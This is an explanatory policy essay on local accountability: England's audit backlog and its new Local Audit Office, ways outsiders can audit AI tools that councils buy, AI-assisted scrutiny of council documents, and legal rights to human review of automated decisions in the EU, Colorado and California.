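In 2024 the government set "backstop" dates by which councils had to publish their accounts with an auditor's opinion, even if the audit was unfinished. *Local audit reform*, a government guide, gives December 13, 2024 as the date for all accounts up to 2022/23. An auditor who ran out of time could issue a disclaimed opinion, which means the auditor lacked the evidence to say whether the accounts were right.

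The local audit backstop cleared the backlog quickly but left many accounts unchecked. McGovern's *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop* (2026) reports that auditors had issued over 91% of opinions for 2024/25 by the deadline of February 27, 2026. About 45% of bodies received a disclaimed opinion. ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026) counts 188 of them.

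The gap takes years to close because each audit starts from the previous year's closing figures. If nobody verified what a council owned in 2023, the auditor in 2024 can't be sure how much it has gained or lost since. The government has also raised the thresholds in the local audit rules to free up auditors' time, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025).

The problem also affects the national accounts. Civil Service World's *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (2026) reports that only 5% of English local authorities submitted audited accounts for 2024/25 on time.

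Without the backstops, though, auditors might still be working through accounts from 2020 that nobody could act on. Giving up on old years freed them to look at recent ones, where a warning can still prevent a loss. But some mistakes or frauds from the years they skipped may never be found.

England is centralizing local audit again. *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the new national office will appoint auditors, set their standards and try to spot problems early. It takes on its duties in stages until April 2027, but ministers can already ask it to examine councils whose accounts are persistently late or inadequate. Its chair, Bill Butler, also chairs Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA). *Survey reveals audit still struggling* (Lepper, 2026) reports that he told MPs in June that local audit had left intensive care but was still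 in "high dependency".

The office may also set up a public audit firm. Murphy and Lakoma report that the government initially wants public auditors to do about 20% to 25% of the work. Brackley and colleagues want 70%, as under the Audit Commission. Even the smaller share would give councils an alternative if a private firm withdrew, provided the office could recruit enough auditors from the same small pool as private firms.

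The English case complicates the argument about local checks, because the auditors were mostly not local professionals and the remedy is a national body. A distant auditor with enough staff and a clear duty can evidently check a council well. The danger came from making all councils depend on a supply of auditors that nobody had a duty to maintain.

### When a council buys AI

A financial audit checks whether a council paid the right amount for its software and recorded it properly. It does not normally test whether the software treats residents correctly. Someone else has to do that, and how much an outsider can find out depends on what the software is for:

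| Use | What an outsider can compare | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Property valuation | Valuations with later sale prices | Mistakes about homes that don't sell |
| Building permits | Decisions and waiting times for similar applications | Plans that people dropped |
| Benefits | The published rules with clients' own files | People who never asked for help |
| Policing | Alerts with what officers found, if the police release both | Incidents the software missed |

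Property valuation is the easiest to audit because valuations can be compared with sale prices. Suppose a county's software values one house at $110,000 and it sells for $100,000, while another valued at $360,000 sells for $400,000. With a 1% property tax, the first owner pays 1.1% of what her house is worth and the second pays 0.9%. Neither would necessarily notice, but if the same thing happens across hundreds of sales, the county is overtaxing people with cheap homes, and a reporter could show it with a spreadsheet, without seeing the model.

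Policing is much harder to check. A resident stopped by police because of a false alert may not know that software was involved, and the police hold nearly all the records.

Although the Medicare pilot is a federal purchase, it shows how much an auditor with access to the results can find without examining the software. EFF obtained Medicare's letters to its vendors through a lawsuit, and the problems described in them were all visible in the vendors' results. An auditor would need more access to explain why a model refuses certain patients.

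A small town may have nobody to bring such a lawsuit, or to fight a trade secrecy claim as a civil liberties group did in Idaho. The town probably has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it could require the vendor to keep every version of the system, record each decision, let an independent auditor run test cases, and allow the results to be published. A large vendor might refuse these terms to a town of 5,000 people but accept them from 300 towns buying together.

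Pooled buying has its own risk, as PSAA's experience shows. One set of terms covered nearly every English council, so its weaknesses did too.

The town also needs someone who understands the system once it is running. A council that depends on its contractor for that knowledge, as Michigan once did, may be unable to inspect its software even if it has every right to.

### Armchair auditors with AI

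When the minister Eric Pickles abolished the Audit Commission, he looked forward to members of the public checking their council's spending as "armchair auditors", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Spending watchdog warns on backlog of audit opinions in local government*. A 2015 code required councils to publish data such as individual payments over £500. But audit assurance still collapsed, and few residents have the time or training to read thousands of lines of payments.

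AI makes local scrutiny of public bodies more realistic. Suppose a county's public bodies produce 1,000 pages of minutes, budgets and contracts a month. At two minutes a page, a reporter would need 33 hours to read them. If software picks out 30 items that look odd and she spends ten minutes checking each, the job takes five hours. A one-person newsroom or a retired accountant interested in the school budget could manage that.

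The software could also compare councils. A resident might see nothing strange in a £90,000 contract for road salt until she learned that six similar councils paid about £50,000. A reporter who covers one town rarely has time to check what other councils pay.

How much this helps depends on three things that software doesn't supply. The reporter has to trust that the software did not miss the important page, which she can test by reading a random sample herself. Someone has to follow up, because minutes seldom record why a contract went to a particular bidder. The findings also have to reach the public. The American newspaper closures raised borrowing costs even though town budgets were public documents, which suggests that newspapers were valuable partly because officials feared their readers.

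AI also can't analyse what councils don't publish. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Overhauling the local audit system* (2026) proposes to abolish the 2015 code, though it would keep a separate one for smaller authorities. The consultation runs until February 8, 2027. If councils then publish less, armchair auditors will lose their material just as they gain the tools to analyse it. Where the auditor has disclaimed the accounts, software will process figures that nobody has verified. It can detect that two numbers disagree, but not that a building in the accounts was demolished years ago.

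Auditors might gain the most from AI. Some of their delays came from valuations and a shortage of trained staff, and AI could match invoices to payments or check valuations against property records. This would help little if the real obstacle were an audit partner's reluctance to sign risky accounts, but it would let the new office's public auditors cover more councils with the same number of people.

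Most of these tools would come from a few large AI suppliers, and a newsroom that relied on one could face the kind of price rise that English councils did. The newsroom is better placed than the councils were, because several companies offer capable models and it can switch quickly if it keeps its own copies of the documents. A problem that is harder to solve is that different models tend to make the same mistakes, so a reporter's AI may miss an error that the council's AI made in drafting the budget. Catching the £90,000 salt contract may still depend on someone who knows how little salt the town used last winter.

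## Rights to human review and rules that keep services local

A legal right to human review can correct a mistake only if the person harmed by the decision uses it, whereas a reporter or an auditor can find mistakes that nobody has complained about. A review is most likely to correct an error if the reviewer has the relevant facts, can change the decision and doesn't answer to people who want it upheld.

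The table compares two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, with laws in Colorado and California. None of the four requires the reviewer to be located near the person affected.

| Law | Facts considered | Power to change the decision | Independence from the decision-maker | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The person's own view | Implied by the right to contest | Not required | In force since 2018 |
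| AI Act, Article 86 | None, since it gives an explanation and no review | None | Not applicable | Uncertain after a partial delay |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Relevant, available primary evidence | Yes | Not in the statute; "whenever feasible" in draft rules | Due to apply from January 1, 2027 |
| California, SB 1120 | Medical history and the treating doctor's recommendation | Yes, a clinician makes the decision | Not required | In force since January 2025 |

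### The European rights

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision, but the article sets no requirements for what the human who intervenes must know.

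A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Courts have made this harder. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German agency's credit score could count as an automated decision if lenders relied on it heavily. Earlier that year an appeals court in Amsterdam sided with several Uber drivers who had lost their accounts, finding that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. Any driver could have invoked Article 22, but these drivers, most of them based in Britain, brought their case to a Dutch court with expert support from Worker Info Exchange, a British group that specializes in drivers' data.

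Article 86 of the AI Act would help with decisions in which a human has taken part. It entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and the main reasons for the result. The organization that uses the AI has to provide this explanation, not the developer, according to agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*. A bank customer doesn't have to track down the vendor. But Article 86 gives her nobody to appeal to, so she has to take the explanation to a court, a regulator or the bank itself.

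She may not even be able to use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. According to the National Law Review, it moved the obligations for AI used in areas such as credit, employment and education from August 2026 to December 2027. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, delays only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 is not in any of them. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2, 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines those systems is in one of the delayed sections. A company could argue that nobody can claim the right until that rule applies.

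### Colorado's right to a second look

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) goes further than Article 86. It covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. Someone who gets a bad result can ask how to see and correct the personal data behind it, and can ask a human to reconsider. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must consider relevant primary evidence and may not simply default to the software's answer. By comparison, a federal adverse action notice gives a refused borrower the reasons but doesn't require the bank to reconsider.

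The law's exceptions exclude many of the people whose cases raise concerns about local scrutiny. The law treats insurers as complying if they are subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms. It also exempts most decisions by health plans and health-care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. A separate Colorado law on AI in health coverage decisions takes effect on the same day, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

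One exception mentions location: a health-care provider qualifies for the HIPAA exemption only if it operates from within Colorado. A telehealth company in another state may therefore owe its Colorado patients a human review that a local hospital does not. This gives local providers a small advantage in paperwork, but it does not bring reviewers closer to patients.

Elsewhere, the organization that made the decision picks the reviewer, and owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) issued in August list factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the harm done, the cost, the organization's size and whether qualified reviewers are available. The last two could work against people in small towns, because a two-branch lender with nobody trained to check its software might owe less than a national bank, even though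 being refused a loan hurts the borrower just as much. The draft does presume that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing.

Two examples in the draft show that what a reviewer must consider depends on what the person asks for. In the first, a property company's software recommends against renewing a tenant's lease because of past violations. She sees from her data that the software had no record that investigators had cleared her of some of them. The reviewer has to consider her evidence. In the second, a store's software refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer can stop after confirming that the software worked as designed and that the shopper's credit score was below the cutoff. Nobody has to consider whether the cutoff makes sense or whether the score fits the shopper's circumstances.

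The attorney general published a revised draft in October and must adopt final rules before January 1. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce objects to much of the draft in his *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), including its presumption that software influenced a decision whenever the reviewer saw the output and reached the same result. This objection is fair, because the presumption would also apply to a careful reviewer who agrees with an accurate tool for her own reasons. However, a business can rebut the presumption by showing that she reviewed the evidence independently.

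Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility cutoffs, because they exercise no discretion. This proposal matters more for benefits. The formula that cut home care in Arkansas was a fixed flowchart with a coding error, and an exclusion this broad could deny human review to people harmed by such a mistake. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations have instead asked for stronger rules.

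Enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and until 2030 businesses usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the department says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust.

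A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI adds some doubt about the start date. In April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked the state's earlier AI law (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the lawsuit could delay the replacement too. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as suspended in October, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the deadline in late November.

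There is no evidence yet on the use of the right to human review, and the planned reports may not supply much. From 2028, the attorney general must report how many enforcement actions he brings and how many chances to fix violations he offers. He does not have to report how many people asked for a human review or how many decisions reviewers reversed.

### California's clinicians

California's Senate Bill 1120 requires human review before an insurer denies care, not only after a patient objects. State-regulated health insurers may use AI to process requests, but only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. That clinician must consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation, and the insurer's software may not rely solely on data about a group of patients. An insurer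 could therefore consider a forecast like nH Predict's, which used other people's records to estimate the length of a nursing stay, but could not deny care on that basis alone.

SB 1120 covers fewer people than its text suggests, because a state generally cannot regulate private Medicare plans or employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. Federal rules have set similar standards for private Medicare plans since 2024. SB 1120 also lets the insurer employ the clinician, who can work from anywhere. No one seems to have published figures on how many refusals these clinicians prevent.

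An older right gives California patients a more independent review. Someone whose insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary can ask the state for a free review by outside doctors, and the insurer has to follow the result. By the main regulator's count, about 70% of patients who asked for one in recent years got the treatment they wanted. As with Medicare appeals, the figure does not show how often insurers are wrong.

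California's new privacy rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027, also create a general right. Businesses must either let people opt out of automated decisions or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. But Zweifel-Keegan explains that the rules apply only if software substantially replaces human judgment. A business can avoid them by having a person analyze the software's output along with other relevant information, as long as that person understands the output and has authority to change the decision. The rules also cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue. Colorado has no such threshold and includes nonprofits.

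### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

All these laws assume that a human reviewer will notice when an automated decision is wrong, but experiments give reason to doubt this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced had a much larger drop, from 80% to 20%.

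Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, and that human sign-off can make a bad system look acceptable.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging evidence from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there saw a risk score for each family and decided whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow these scores than correct ones, even though going against some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

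The hotline staff had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, so a strange score stood out. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read. Other differences between the studies could matter too, but loan officers in Zhejiang also did better when they used facts that the lender's AI did not have. Reviewers probably correct more errors when they bring separate information than when they re-examine what the software has already processed.

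This favors reviewing objections over routinely signing off on refusals. An objection usually includes new information, such as a missing test result or a doctor's account of what happened last time. Reviewers reverse most appealed refusals in private Medicare plans. By contrast, the clinician who must sign each refusal in Medicare's WISeR pilot may see only the file the software used.

Colorado's August draft would ban automated decision software from the human review. This would protect against a second model repeating the first one's mistake, but it could also rule out useful help. Law students who checked default judgments in Los Angeles were faster and more accurate with an AI assistant. A better rule might let reviewers use AI after they have written down their own view.

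Requiring human sign-off is also fairly cheap. Private Medicare plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. If a clinician spent 20 minutes on each refusal at $150 an hour, the reviews would cost about $205 million, or $4 for each of the 52.8 million requests. Delay may be a bigger problem than the expense, especially where few specialists can review unusual cases.

### A right that needs an expert

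In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's rules, argues that a right to review is of little use unless a person can identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. How hard this is depends on the mistake. The tenant in Colorado's example could see without a lawyer that her record was incomplete, because she had lived through the events in it, and a chatbot could have helped her write the request.

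Someone hurt by the coding error in Arkansas would have had much more trouble using the right to human review effectively. The nurse's answers about her were accurate, so if she had asked for a review, she could have said only that her hours were too low. She would have needed someone who could compare her case with others and recalculate the result.

A right to human review is worth less where people cannot reach an expert who could spot the error. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two counties, and only an expert would recognize the mistakes. In the first county, a legal-aid office hears from 20 of them and wins 15 cases. In the second, five people ask for a review on their own and one succeeds. The law is the same in both counties, but reviews correct 15 times as many errors in the first. If the mistakes were simple factual ones, the gap might almost disappear.

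The expert does not have to live in the county. A national group can help, as Worker Info Exchange did for the Uber drivers. But people have to know such help exists, and many would not think to look for it. Better notices would help. Colorado's law requires a notice to explain the right to review, but not to name anyone who could help. Adding the phone number of the nearest legal-aid office would cost very little.

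### Banking hubs and access to cash

Other rules try to keep services local rather than give residents rights against distant ones. Britain has lost more than 6,000 bank branches since 2015. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, its financial regulator now requires large banks to check whether closing a branch would leave local people without reasonable access to cash. If it would, the bank must provide another way to get cash before it closes the branch.

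The replacement is often a banking hub, which several banks share and pay for. Post Office staff handle deposits and withdrawals for customers of any participating bank, and an employee from each of the main banks visits on a set day of the week. Well over 100 hubs had opened by 2025, and the government has promised 350 by the end of this parliament.

Hubs are a sensible way to protect access to cash, which is the law's purpose. A shopkeeper can deposit her takings without driving to the next town, and sharing premises costs each bank less than keeping its own branch. But the rules don't protect local judgment about loans. Small firms in the United States borrowed less after a branch closed, even when the bank had another one nearby, probably because they had lost a loan officer who knew them. A bank employee who visits once a week and has no say over lending is unlikely to replace that officer.

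Banks could make more use of a hub by letting a builder talk from its private room to a distant loan officer with real authority. The Chinese lender's officers learned useful facts about borrowers in half-hour video meetings. No British rule requires banks to offer such conversations, and they would raise the cost of a service that banks' other customers ultimately pay for, including people who never use cash.

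### Licensing as a safeguard

A state can reserve certain decisions for licensed people, as California does for medical necessity. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act is milder. It prohibits companies from presenting a chatbot's answers as equivalent to a licensed professional's services, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. People can still ask a chatbot about legal matters such as a lease.

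Licensing helps because the license holder has a reputation and a livelihood to lose. A medical board, for example, can discipline a doctor who signs refusals without reading them.

Licensing does little to keep that person nearby, because one license can cover a whole state or, through an interstate compact, many states. It can also reduce access. A 2015 White House report found that licensing across occupations raised prices by 3% to 16%, and that most studies showed no improvement in quality. Those studies compared licensed people with less regulated people, not with AI, and poor quality is harder to detect in medicine than in most occupations. But where there is no doctor or lawyer, reserving a task for one may mean that nobody does it. This was the argument for waiving Utah's rules to let software renew prescriptions.

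Professionals also have an interest in rules that reserve work for them. Drafting a simple will and deciding to end a patient's nursing care both require judgment, but a mistake in the second is much harder to undo. A rule that covers only refusals, as California's does, protects patients without requiring a clinician to review every approval. It also brings clinicians less income than a rule requiring a visit for each prescription.

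### Sharing telehealth revenue with rural hospitals

Rural hospitals appear to lose income when their patients see urban doctors by video, so one remedy is to make the urban provider share the proceeds. Medicare already has a small version of this, a fee of about $30 that it can pay a clinic for hosting a patient during a video visit.

That fee is far too small to replace what rural hospitals lose. Cornaggia and colleagues put the average loss after a telehealth parity law at about $380,000 a year. A hospital would need to host about 12,700 visits a year to recover that much, or roughly 50 every working day.

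Most of the money comes from care after the video visit. If an urban hospital gave up 10% of the payment for a $20,000 operation, the rural hospital would receive $2,000 and could cover its loss with 190 such patients. But American law forbids paying for referrals of Medicare patients, because such payments encourage hospitals to send people for treatment they don't need. A lawful arrangement would have to pay the rural hospital for work it does, such as tests before an operation and care afterwards. Unlike a plain subsidy, that would also give its doctors a reason to keep examining the patient. No strong study seems to have tested whether these arrangements keep hospitals open.

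A charge on visits to urban doctors may also be unfair to patients, because some rural residents choose those doctors for their better care and the charge would discourage them from going. A public grant would instead spread the cost over all taxpayers, but it could support a weak hospital as easily as a good one.

### Paying for advocates

Public money can also go directly to people who contest decisions. Federal law has funded an independent advocacy organization for disabled people in every US state since the 1970s. Michigan's is Disability Rights Michigan, whose attorney found the likely error in Marie Noon's Medicaid case.

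Funding advocates has an advantage over protecting branches or licenses because it pays for scrutiny directly, rather than supporting a business that may provide some as a by-product. Its weakness is that governments are paying for challenges to their own decisions and can cut the money when the challenges succeed.

It is less clear whether these advocates should work in many towns or in one central team. Suppose a state has 50 counties, and software wrongly refuses 100 people a year in each. A lawyer costs $125,000 including overhead. For the figures below, suppose also that 12% of those people seek help if someone local is available, and 4% if there is only a distant office.

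| Illustrative plan | Yearly cost | People helped | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer in each county | $6.25 million | 600 | $10,417 |
| Ten lawyers in one central team | $1.25 million | 200 | $6,250 |
| The central team plus a part-time helper in each county | $2.25 million | 600 | $3,750 |

The central team costs less per person than the county lawyers but reaches only a third as many people. Adding a helper in each county at $20,000 a year, perhaps in a library or a clinic, works best because finding clients and arguing their cases take different skills. A helper can notice that a neighbor's care has been cut and collect her papers, and a specialist who sees such cases every week can then work out what went wrong.

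The comparison is somewhat unfair to the county lawyers, because they would also have time for evictions, wills and much else. It also assumes that people would trust a part-time helper as much as a lawyer they already know, as Bradley Ledgerwood knew Kevin De Liban in Arkansas.

A government could find errors that affect many people at once at lower cost by checking decisions before anyone complains. Recalculating 100 randomly chosen Arkansas assessments by hand, at two hours each, would have taken about a quarter of the time Legal Aid's lawyers spent on the federal case. A state could give this job to a permanent office, much as England is now doing for council accounts. But the office would still need to hear from people harmed by a rule that the software applied correctly, as the Dutch parents were.
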